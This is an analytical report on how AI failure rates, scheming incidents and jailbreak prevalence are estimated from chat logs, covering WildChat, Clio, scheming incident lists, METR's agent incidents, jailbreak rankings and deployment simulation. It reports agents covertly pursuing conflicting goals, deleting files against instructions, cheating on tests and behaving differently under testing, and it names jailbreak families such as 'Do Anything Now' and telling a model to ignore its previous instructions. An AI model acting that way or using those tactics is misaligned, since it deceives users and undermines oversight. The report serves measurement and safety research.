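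In the WildChat paper's sample of 1,000 conversations, coding made up 6.7%, while creative writing and help with writing made up 61.9%, although the paper suggests that its technical audience could lead to a prevalence of coding questions. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English WildChat conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role-play and erotica. A small group of very active users dominated this fiction. One of them returned to the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations.

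WildChat contains a lot of fiction, so the model has many opportunities to write graphic violence or sexual content but few to misstate what it did with a software tool. Failure rates estimated from WildChat are therefore probably too high for some failures and too low for others, although Williams and colleagues found that most were within a factor of three of the rates in ChatGPT.

The measured mix of uses also depends on who defines the categories. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a study of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, put coding at 15% to 25% of conversations in each collection it compared, including WildChat. That is at least twice the share that Zhao and colleagues found. Analysts comparing the mix of uses in two logs should therefore run the same classifier on both.

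### WildChat and Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson did this for the later release, WildChat-4.8M, and for a sample of 11,905 Bing Copilot users. To include enough very active users to study, they drew about 250 Copilot users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another 250 with 50 or more. GPT-4o-mini labelled the topic and purpose of every conversation. The table compares light users, active on at most 10 days, with heavy users, active on at least 26.

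| Share of conversations about | Copilot, light | Copilot, heavy | WildChat, light | WildChat, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

WildChat resembles Copilot's heavy users more than its light ones. Hicke and Tomlinson measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The topics in WildChat as a whole diverged by 0.28 from those of Copilot's light users and by 0.19 from those of its heavy users. For purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating a text, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26. They conclude that WildChat contains far too many "power users" and does not represent typical use.

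Activity explains only part of the difference, though. Even light WildChat users used 21.6% of their conversations for creative writing, more than three times the share among heavy Copilot users. Some of these light users may be heavy users who changed networks, but this cannot explain why creative writing is so common in WildChat as a whole.

Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it is part of a search engine. Looking up information made up 62% of its users' tasks at the start of the study and 49% at the end. In WildChat the share fell from 32% to 17% over a different period. The two groups of users differ greatly, but the comparison doesn't show which is closer to the users of ChatGPT or Claude.

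### Gaps in company logs

A company doesn't have to recruit volunteers, but its own rules limit which conversations its researchers can study. This table shows how the exclusions in OpenAI's 2026 study could affect failure rates. The right-hand column is conjecture, since the sample contains no evidence about the excluded traffic.

| Missing from the sample | How its failures might differ |
|---|---|
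| Users who opted out of data use | They may discuss more private matters |
| Temporary Chats | People may choose them for sensitive subjects |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | More office work, and probably less sexual content |
| API traffic | Scripts, and other companies' products with their own instructions |
| Codex, the coding agent | Long sessions with many chances to misreport work |
| Chats with file attachments | The model can misreport what a file contains |
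| OpenAI employees | More deliberate testing |

The study also covered only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues ran a separate experiment on about 120,000 Codex sessions, all from OpenAI's own employees. Neither sample therefore included customers' coding sessions, even though those are where an agent could damage a customer's files.

Anthropic's *Clio* study similarly leaves out Team, Enterprise and API customers, as well as those with "zero retention" agreements. So the published figures from both companies mostly describe individuals using a chat window.

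### Categories that privacy rules remove

Privacy rules can also remove results after the analysis. In Clio, a language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar conversations into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A final check removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information.

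*CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information could leak from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. That minimum would hide every cluster below 5 per 100,000 conversations in a run of a million, and every cluster below 50 per 100,000 in a run of 100,000. "Calculator hacking", the browser-tool misuse first seen in GPT-5.1, occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At that rate, 100,000 single-reply conversations would include about 35 cases, too few to form a visible cluster.

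Clio might not reveal a type of failure that occurs across many tasks, even in a million conversations. It usually groups conversations by what the user wanted, so the cases could be scattered across clusters about homework, budgets and recipes. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts per cluster, which hides patterns such as one person trying the same jailbreak a thousand times.

Formal privacy guarantees can require even larger clusters. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one record. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) applies it to the size of each cluster and releases nothing about clusters whose noisy count is below 50. It used 2,000 records, so categories with less than about 2.5% of the records tend to be left out, and whether those close to the limit appear depends on the noise.

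A category missing from such a list may therefore still occur in the log, but too rarely to reach the limit. Small categories can also add up. Discarding 300 clusters of 40 conversations each from a run of a million would remove 1.2% of all conversations. A company can publish the total number of conversations in the discarded clusters without describing any of them. It can also run a judge over the whole log to count a failure it has already defined, as OpenAI did, because the total need not reveal anything about a single user. The thresholds mainly limit the discovery of new kinds of failure.

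### Reweighting to known shares

If an analyst knows how the people in a log differ from all users, reweighting can correct for it. The analyst divides the records into groups, calculates the failure rate r in each, and averages the rates using each group's share W of all traffic instead of its share of the log:

estimated rate = Σ W × r

Here is a hypothetical log in which heavy users are overrepresented:

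| Group | Share of log | Share of all traffic | Failures per 100,000 in log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 80% | 40% | 20 |
| Light users | 20% | 60% | 100 |

The raw rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36 per 100,000. The reweighted rate is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68, almost twice as high.

The reweighted estimate is correct only if, within each group, the missing traffic fails at the same rate as the traffic in the log. Suppose that half of the light users' traffic comes from people who refused to let their data be used, and that this half fails at a rate of 300 per 100,000. The true rate for light users is then 200, and the overall rate is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 200 = 128. The reweighted estimate is still 68, and nothing in the log shows that it is wrong.

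For example, reweighting WildChat to match Copilot's mix of light, moderate and heavy users would not make their shares of creative writing match, and neither would any other weights based on activity. Creative writing makes up between 14.9% and 21.6% of conversations in all three WildChat groups, so any weighted average of them also lies in that range. In Copilot's three groups, it makes up between 3.5% and 6.4%.

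Weighting by topic as well would correct the share of creative writing, but the weights would be so unequal that they would raise the variance of the estimate. To match Copilot's light users, each travel conversation by a light WildChat user would need a weight of about 5.3 and each creative writing conversation a weight of 0.16, so one travel conversation would count as much as 33 creative writing conversations. Differences within each topic would also remain, because the stories people write on an anonymous website may not resemble those they write in a search engine. Weighting also can't correct for a group with no records, such as the API customers missing from OpenAI's sample, because the log provides no failure rate for that group.

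### Bounds when 30% of traffic is unseen

When the missing traffic could differ in unknown ways, the analyst can calculate how far it could move the result. Suppose a log covers 70% of a company's traffic and contains 20 failures per 100,000 records. If x is the failure rate in the other 30%, the overall rate is:

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × x

If we assume nothing about x, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100,000 per 100,000, which would put the overall rate between 14 and 30,014 per 100,000. Only the lower bound is useful, so the analyst has to set a limit on how much worse the unseen traffic could be.

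| Failure rate in unseen traffic, compared with seen traffic | Overall rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Zero | 14 |
| Half | 17 |
| The same | 20 |
| 3 times | 32 |
| 10 times | 74 |

The overall rate would be double the measured one if the unseen traffic failed 4.3 times as often as the rest. A difference that large is plausible for some kinds of content, since the share of toxic user turns varied by a factor of 38 among the three collections of real chats.

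Sampling error adds to the uncertainty about unseen traffic. If the 95% interval for the seen traffic is 15 to 25, and the analyst assumes the unseen traffic fails between half and three times as often, the combined range is about 13 to 40. A larger log could narrow that range only to about 17 to 32.

A small sample of the missing traffic would help much more. If a reliable judge found no failures in 10,000 randomly chosen records from the unseen 30%, the rule of three would put the failure rate in that traffic at no more than 30 per 100,000. If the measured rate of 20 per 100,000 for the other 70% were exact, the overall rate would then be between 14 and 23. Some gaps are easier to sample than others. Engineers could make OpenAI's software handle chats with attachments, but sampling the chats of people who opted out of data use would require their permission.

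### Incidents without a denominator

A list of publicly reported incidents contains only failures, so it can't give a failure rate. If N is the number of interactions with AI systems, the expected number of incidents on the list is roughly:

count = N × θ × a₁

The count goes up if people use AI more, if it fails more often, or if people report more of the failures they encounter.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, built such a list at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the user's or developer's. Their list also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent deleting files after being told not to. They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat.

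| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed an automated screen | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming | 895 |
| Distinct incidents, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 698 |

A cheap language model screened the posts, with instructions to include borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubts about credibility. Raising the minimum score to 6 would have left 182 incidents.

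Nobody outside the companies can turn the 698 incidents into a rate of scheming, because that requires counting all the interactions in which an AI system could have schemed. An article on the technology site Sify divided the incidents by about 180,000 posts, got 0.39%, and concluded that AI does not scheme 99.61% of the time, but a model had already picked out those posts as possible reports of misbehaviour. The number of incidents also depends on which list is used. The OECD's incident monitor covers the whole study in a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

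### The 4.9-fold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the screen rose 1.7-fold, and the number of posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

If the incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the rise is about 3.8-fold to 6.4-fold, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Incidents also rose almost three times as fast as screened posts, which suggests that the rise does not just reflect more complaints about AI in general.

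Several explanations remain. The period saw the release of the agent framework OpenClaw and of several models designed for long tasks with tools, so people probably gave agents much more work. As an illustration, if agent use tripled and users became 1.7 times as likely to post about an incident with good evidence, the count would rise 5.1-fold with no change in how often agents misbehaved per task. If agent use only doubled, with the same change in posting, the failure rate per task would have to rise by about 44% to produce the 4.9-fold increase.

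Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They say their method can't establish how often the behaviour occurs or reliably track changes in models' tendency to scheme, and that wider use of agents and changes in reporting may have contributed to the rise. They argue that the list is still useful because it shows that behaviour previously seen mainly in experiments also occurs in real use, it provides hypotheses to test, and a sudden spike can prompt an investigation. They compare it to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report side effects of medicines, and to the reporting of near misses in aviation.

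They also argue that the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, because many users don't notice such behaviour, don't post about it or have to keep their work confidential. These are good reasons to think they missed many incidents. However, some of the 698 they counted may be fake screenshots or ordinary mistakes that look like scheming, which would make the count too high.

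The project continued as the Loss of Control Observatory. It counted 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News reports presented this as a near doubling, but July's total was slightly below the 319 incidents found in the 32 days to 12 March. If Sina's total of 1,664 for 2026 runs to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents each, and June was unusually quiet. The centre said incidents were more frequent in the latest two months than ever before, according to a Russian report, *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the counting method has changed.

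Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that most of the incidents recorded that year came from software developers. Developers use agents heavily and can recognise when one has ignored an instruction. A similar failure in a hospital or a government office would be much less likely to appear on X.

### Who discloses, and when

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, and staff chose them as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

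Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic has by far the most public cases mainly because it published detailed descriptions. The list also can't be used to estimate how often misbehaving agents deceive people. Deception and overreach occur together in 25 of the 44 cases, but METR's staff chose some cases because they were interesting and included others only if the description was detailed enough. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called on AI companies to track incidents systematically.

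Data from older reporting systems come with similar warnings. NASA tells users of its Aviation Safety Reporting System that they can't infer how common a problem is from the number of voluntary reports about it. Data from VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, carry a warning that the reports alone can't show how often a problem occurs or whether a vaccine caused it. But health authorities know roughly how many doses people have received, and aviation authorities know how many flights took off. AI companies could publish the equivalent, the number of agent sessions each month. Dividing incidents by sessions would still give only the rate of reported failures, but it would remove the effect of growing use.

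Delays in reporting can also create false trends. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that incident databases can take days, weeks or months to add a case. Suppose 100 incidents occur every month, and a database contains half of them by the end of that month, 80% a month later and all of them after two months. At the end of June, it would show 100 incidents for April, 80 for May and 50 for June, which would look like a steep decline even though the number of incidents stayed the same. If the delays are stable, dividing each count by the share usually recorded by that point gives the correct figure of 100 for each month. Sorting incidents by the date they entered the database would cause a different error, because a batch of old cases added in one week would look like a surge.

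## Which jailbreak types are most common?

A ranking of jailbreaks can change completely depending on what the analyst counts, as it does for WildChat's conversations from 2023 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues noticed that many jailbreak prompts there were exact copies of prompts circulating online, and they counted how often people used the seven most prominent. The models are long out of date, so the figures describe past use. The table adds each prompt's rank in brackets. The last column is an estimate, the number of uses multiplied by the share of replies flagged.

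| Prompt | Uses | Distinct users | Share of replies flagged | Flagged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,903 (1) | 211 (3) | 61.8% (4) | 2,413 (1) |
| "Do Anything Now" | 2,337 (2) | 531 (1) | 15.8% (7) | 370 (4) |
| B | 1,684 (3) | 294 (2) | 68.3% (2) | 1,151 (2) |
| C | 883 (4) | 88 (4) | 65.9% (3) | 582 (3) |
| D | 408 (5) | 56 (6) | 60.8% (5) | 248 (5) |
| E | 356 (6) | 72 (5) | 38.4% (6) | 137 (7) |
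| F | 274 (7) | 45 (7) | 71.2% (1) | 195 (6) |

Prompt A ranks first by uses but third by users, because its average user sent it 18 or 19 times. "Do Anything Now", a general-purpose role-play prompt, had the most users but the smallest share of its replies flagged. Prompt F had the largest share flagged, although it ranks last by both uses and users. A company measuring how much unwanted text got through would count flagged replies, and "Do Anything Now" ranks fourth by that count.

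The share of replies flagged is a poor measure of success, though. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak attempt as successful if either of two toxicity classifiers flagged the reply, which favours prompts that ask for sexual text. One of the classifiers labelled 88.5% of the toxic user turns in WildChat as sexual, and three of the seven prompts have names that refer to erotica or adult content. If someone used "Do Anything Now" to get advice on fraud, the classifiers would probably not flag a calm, detailed answer, so the attempt would count as a failure. The classifiers also flagged 6.6% of all chatbot turns, so some flagged replies have nothing to do with a jailbreak.

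Timing could distort the comparison too. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models on 27 June 2023, so a prompt people used mostly before then would look more effective than an equally good one that spread later.

Zhao and colleagues chose the seven prompts because they were prominent, so the table can't show whether a rarer prompt worked better than F. It also leaves out jailbreaks that people wrote themselves instead of copying. Finding the most common type of jailbreak requires a wider collection of jailbreaks, sorted into categories.

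### Rankings from websites, students and chatbot logs

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where people published jailbreaks, into three types. "Pretending", which covers role play and other invented situations, appeared in 97.4% of the prompts. "Privilege escalation", which claims special access to the model, appeared in 18.0%, and "attention shifting", which disguises the request as a different task, appeared in 6.4%.

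These figures count each prompt once, regardless of how many people used it. The website also collected finished prompts that people thought worth sharing, so improvised attempts and most failures are missing. Liu and colleagues say pretending is the most common type partly because it is simple, while the other types take more technical knowledge. People may also have copied and modified existing prompts. Liu and colleagues tested four numbered versions of "Do Anything Now", and such versions count as separate prompts.

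Character role play was the most common pattern. Judging by the number of test runs, it appeared in 70 of the 78 prompts, but its success rate of 87.4% was only sixth among the ten patterns. The pattern with the highest rate, 93.5%, appeared in just two prompts. All ten rates are inflated because ChatGPT always answered two of the eight kinds of request in the test.

Jailbreak prompts were more evenly distributed among types in a larger collection. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They linked prompts with similar wording and found 131 groups, about 91% of which contained fewer than nine prompts. The most widely spread group consisted of "Do Anything Now" and its close variants.

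The choice of platforms affects this ranking. Two of the 11 largest groups appeared only on FlowGPT, a website that supplied 29% of the prompts, so a study of Reddit and Discord alone would have missed both. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the prompts, so a type that seems to be gaining popularity may just be popular on the platform where people have started posting. Some Discord users asked others not to spread their prompts, to avoid detection, so a collection of public posts would undercount these prompts. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) still cites the 131 groups in its account of recurring jailbreak strategies.

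*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. 48 master's students in Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva, a small Italian language model. They had nine kinds of task, such as provoking biased answers or extracting a hidden word, and produced 1,364 dialogues. The researchers labelled the techniques by hand and grouped them into seven families.

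| Family | Dialogues | Share of dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |

These figures show what students try in a two-hour class when a teacher has set the goal. Most chatbot users have different aims, and a determined attacker has more time. The success rates also depend on the tasks. Getting the model to break arbitrary restrictions succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 13.6% for all tasks. Excluding that task, "Do Anything Now" was the students' most effective combination of techniques, although it had the lowest share of flagged replies in WildChat. The student result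 is based on 7 successes in 22 dialogues, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 14% to 55%.

Other groups of attackers prefer other methods. SC Media's *LLM attacks take just 42 seconds on average, 20% of jailbreaks succeed* describes a report on attacks against applications built on language models, in which the most common jailbreak was telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Researchers selected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers, for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), and 19 of them used ciphers, while only a tenth of the students' dialogues used any kind of encoding.

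The ranking closest to ordinary use comes from *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), which used single-turn conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that OpenAI's Moderation tool had flagged. The researchers sent each prompt to another model with only light safety training and kept the 16,854 that produced a harmful reply. GPT-4 then labeled the tactics in each prompt, and software grouped labels with similar definitions. This gave 105,438 labels, about six per prompt, in 5,688 groups.

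The 20 largest groups made up only a small fraction of the total, so no single tactic dominates by this count. But the selection leaves out jailbreaks that Moderation did not flag and those that failed on the second model. The researchers also defined tactics very broadly. The 35 examples they gave GPT-4 include asking politely and requesting a particular writing style, which people also do in innocent messages.

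### How categories change the order

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* also shows how much the size of the categories matters. When its researchers looked for common themes in the wording of the tactics, instead of counting the groups, role play was among the most frequent. The same data can therefore support the claim that role play is one of the leading approaches or that there is no leading tactic. The researchers chose how similar two tactics had to be to belong to the same group, and a lower threshold would have produced fewer, larger groups.

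Splitting one category can change which jailbreak type is most common. In the dialogues where students combined several techniques, Giarrusso and colleagues found role play 331 times, attempts to make the model ignore its context 244 times, and requests with a harmless-looking purpose 240 times. But 240 of the role-play cases asked the model to act as another AI. If these had their own category, only 91 role-play cases would remain, and attempts to make the model ignore its context would be the most common type.

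Merging categories can also change the ranking. Privilege escalation and conflicting goals both include attempts to persuade the model that its rules do not apply. Combined, they would cover 624 dialogues if every privilege escalation dialogue also carried the conflicting goals label, and 724 if none did. If the total were above 696, the merged category would overtake impersonation and fiction.

A dialogue can have several labels, so the analyst must also choose how to count them. The seven families have 2,296 labels in total, and impersonation and fiction accounts for 51% of dialogues but 30% of labels. Both figures are correct, but if two studies each reported one, they could seem to disagree. Among dialogues that used a single technique, the harmless-looking purpose is the most common, with 51 cases. An analyst could instead assign each dialogue to its main technique, which makes the shares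 add up to 100% but requires someone to judge which technique mattered most.

Automatic labelling can also change the ranking if the judge detects some types better than others. Suppose type X appears in 40% of attempts and type Y in 20%. A judge that detects 30% of X and 80% of Y would report X in 12% of attempts and Y in 16%. Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 91 successful jailbreaks by showing it each conversation without the model's final reply. Even with their list of types in its instructions, it identified on average only 26% of the families that people had labelled, though it detected that an attempt was taking place in 78% of cases. Automatic labels could therefore give a fair estimate of the number of attempts but a misleading ranking of their types.

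### Two datasets that look like traffic

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023 to test jailbreak detectors. Jailbreaks make up 16.6% of the records, but this share results from how the researchers assembled the data. They took the benign queries from WildChat and added about 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat and 900 from a collection of forum and website posts.

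The WildChat part better reflects how often jailbreaks occur in real conversations. Piet and colleagues sent its prompts to another model, read the 1,200 that led to a flagged reply, and found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.27% of the WildChat prompts. This is about one-sixtieth of the share in the whole dataset. It is probably too low, because the search missed any jailbreak that failed on the other model. The seven copied prompts that Zhao and colleagues counted alone make up 0.37% of all turns in WildChat, or 0.95% of conversations if each use was in a separate conversation.

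The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common jailbreaks are among the queries it screens. Piet and colleagues' detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign queries. At those rates, more than 99% of its flags would be correct in their dataset, but about 73% would be correct if only 0.27% of queries were jailbreaks.

The dataset's changes over time also come from simulated prompt choices, not observed use. JailbreakChat let users vote for prompts that worked, and archived copies of the site record the votes. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts at random. Each draw had an equal chance of imitating a novice, who picks prompts in proportion to their net votes, or an experienced user, who picks them in proportion to how fast their votes are rising.

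Suppose one prompt has 900 votes and has stopped gaining any, while another has 100 votes and is gaining ten a day. Novices choose the older prompt 90% of the time, and experienced users always choose the newer one. The newer prompt gets 55% of uses if the two groups are the same size, but the older one gets 72% if 80% of users are novices. Nobody measured the proportion of novices, so a chart of the most popular jailbreak each month depends on what proportion is assumed. Piet and colleagues openly call the sample synthetic, and it suits their purpose of testing whether detectors can keep up as jailbreaks change.

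Their definition covered only universal jailbreaks, which work with any forbidden request, so it also left out much of the role play that other rankings count. They excluded 1,036 prompts from FlowGPT that were mostly long stories written to obtain one kind of explicit content.

In contrast, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, used a very broad definition of a jailbreak. They pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six datasets and counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's text and the chatbot's text were toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's text was toxic.

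| Label | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | 36,288 | 1.6% |
| Unsuccessful jailbreak | 73,941 | 3.3% |
| Normal | 2,114,400 | 95.0% |

This rule counts a request to translate a pasted abusive email as a successful jailbreak, but it misses a politely disguised request that obtains instructions for a crime, because neither side wrote anything toxic. Creo and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that intent is hard to measure in real conversations and that the harm lies in what the model produces. That is a reasonable case for counting toxic exchanges, but not for calling them jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues read 1,200 prompts that had led to flagged replies and found that only 4.5% were jailbreaks by their narrower definition. If the same share applied to the 36,288, only about 1,600 would count as jailbreaks.

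The definition may also help explain the paper's main finding, that jailbreaks are no more complex than normal conversations. If most of the "jailbreaks" are ordinary conversations with toxic words in them, the two groups should be similar in complexity. The shares in the table also depend on the mix of datasets. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat supply 89% of the conversations, and the pool includes two sets from hacking events, where people came to test models.

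### How certain is a rank?

Resampling whole users shows how uncertain a rank is, as it does for a rate. The analyst re-ranks the jailbreak types in each resample and reports the range covering the middle 95% of each type's ranks. If a type ranks third with a range of 2 to 6, the analyst should not headline it as the third most common.

To compare two jailbreak types, the analyst subtracts each user's count for one type from their count for the other, then adds up the differences. For rare types, the standard error of the total is approximately the square root of the sum of the squared differences. This estimate accounts for people who use both types.

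The analyst also needs to allow for the number of comparisons. Seven prompts form 21 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about one false difference on average if all the prompts were equally common. Testing only the six pairs that are adjacent in the ranking does not avoid this, because the ranking comes from the same data. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by 21, which raises the required difference from 1.96 standard errors to 3.04.

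In WildChat, 531 users sent "Do Anything Now" and 294 sent prompt B, a difference of 237. If no one used both prompts, the standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of the two counts, √825 or 28.7, so the gap is 8.3 standard errors. Prompt C had 88 users and prompt E had 72, a difference of 16 with a standard error of 12.6, so that gap is only 1.3 standard errors. If some people used both prompts in a pair, the standard error would be smaller.

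A prompt's best possible rank is one more than the number of prompts clearly ahead of it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of prompts minus the number clearly behind it.

| Prompt | Users | Rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" | 531 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 294 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 211 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 88 | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| E | 72 | 5 | 4 to 7 |
| D | 56 | 6 | 4 to 7 |
| F | 45 | 7 | 5 to 7 |

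The top three places in the ranking are reliable, but the order of the other four is mostly uncertain. These ranges show how the ranking might change with another group of users recruited the same way. They don't account for the bias from recruiting through a technical website and Reddit.

Ranks by number of uses are less certain, because they depend on how unevenly people used each prompt. If all users of a prompt used it equally often, the standard error would be 269 uses for prompt A and 101 for "Do Anything Now". The lead of 1,566 uses would then be 5.5 standard errors, well above 3.04.

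But one person could account for prompt A's whole lead. Suppose a single user had sent it 2,000 times. About 37% of resamples would leave that person out, and prompt A would then have around 1,900 uses, fewer than the 2,337 of "Do Anything Now". Anyone can check whether this happened using the scrambled IP addresses in the public release.

Success rates are even harder to rank. Zhao and colleagues single out prompt F for its 71.2% success rate, but prompt B is only 2.8 percentage points lower, and the standard error of that difference is 3.0 points even if all uses are independent. With a design effect of 4, we could not distinguish between any of the five prompts with success rates from 60.8% to 71.2%, though prompt E and "Do Anything Now" would still be clearly lower.

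Impersonation and fiction also had a fragile lead among the students in Rome, appearing in 72 more dialogues than conflicting goals did. If 300 dialogues used both types, 720 used only one of them, and the standard error of the difference would be √720, or about 27. The lead would then be 2.7 standard errors. But each student produced 28 dialogues on average, and a correlation of about 0.11 between dialogues by the same student would give a design effect of 4. That would double the standard error and cut the lead to 1.3 standard errors.

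Ranking a long list of jailbreak types reliably is nearly impossible. The 5,688 groups in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* form about 16 million pairs, so after correcting for that many comparisons, two groups would have to differ by almost six standard errors before one could be ranked above the other. Publishing the combined share of the largest groups, with an interval, would make more sense than ranking them.

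### What holds across the sources

Role play and fiction are at or near the top of most rankings of jailbreaks written in ordinary language. They lead by a wide margin in the prompts from JailbreakChat and narrowly among the students in Rome, and they are among the most common themes in the tactics from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The most widely posted group of prompts and the prompt with the most users in WildChat also belong to this type. Role play and fiction rank lower in attacks on applications and in jailbreaks by experienced red-teamers.

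This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sources overlap. JailbreakChat supplied all 78 prompts used by Liu and colleagues, 79 of the 1,405 collected by Shen and colleagues, and most of the jailbreaks in the dataset by Piet and colleagues. WildChat's users copied prompts from the internet, and some of the students in Rome tried "Do Anything Now". A few prompts that became famous in 2023 could therefore explain much of the agreement.

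The finding that jailbreaks usually combine several techniques has better support. It appears in both hand-labelled dialogues and automatically labelled logs, and in both successful and failed attempts. So "half of jailbreaks use role play" is a safer statement than "half of jailbreaks are role play", as long as the writer also specifies the group of people and the period.

The order may be different today, because the chatbot logs behind these rankings date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since trained their models to resist well-known prompts. By November 2023, the success rate had fallen below 10% for 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested on ChatGPT. People have little reason to keep sending a prompt that no longer works, so a type can become less common even if its users keep trying to jailbreak models.

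Frequency is also a poor guide to danger, since a common prompt that produces erotica may matter less than a rare one that helps someone break into a computer system. In *Explained*, Kumari describes a new framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The framework is meant to give developers a shared way to measure the severity of attempts to bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards. If companies adopt it, they could publish the number of users and attempts at each level of severity, which would be more useful than a list of the most common techniques.

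## Do rates measured on one set of conversations hold for another?

A failure rate from WildChat describes people who used a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024, and a rate from last winter's ChatGPT traffic describes the model that was running then. People usually want to use such rates to estimate something else, such as how often a newer model will fail, or how often failures occur in a log that only the company can see. OpenAI's research on deployment simulation, published in June 2026, is the most direct test of how well this works.

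In a deployment simulation, researchers take real past conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have a new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that a judge flags is a forecast of the new model's failure rate after release.

### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues forecast failure rates for GPT-5.4 from conversations between users and GPT-5.2, the previous model in their study. They worked in five steps:

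1. They picked user messages at random from the GPT-5.2 conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and discarded the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply, running in software that imitated the live ChatGPT system and its tools.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had defined yet.
4. The researchers fixed the judge's instructions for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of simulated replies that the judge flagged became the forecast.
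5. After release, the same judge applied the same instructions to GPT-5.4's replies to real users. This gave the realised rate.

In the simulation, the new model writes only one reply per conversation. In real use, it would have written the earlier replies too, and the user would have reacted to them. A model that slowly draws people into depending on it could therefore look safer in the simulation than it is. The forecast rate of harmful emotional reliance was 10.6 per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 32.1, though other errors could explain the gap. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

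Models behave differently when they recognise a test, but that is unlikely to have distorted these forecasts much. When asked to tell real use from tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for conventional test sets.

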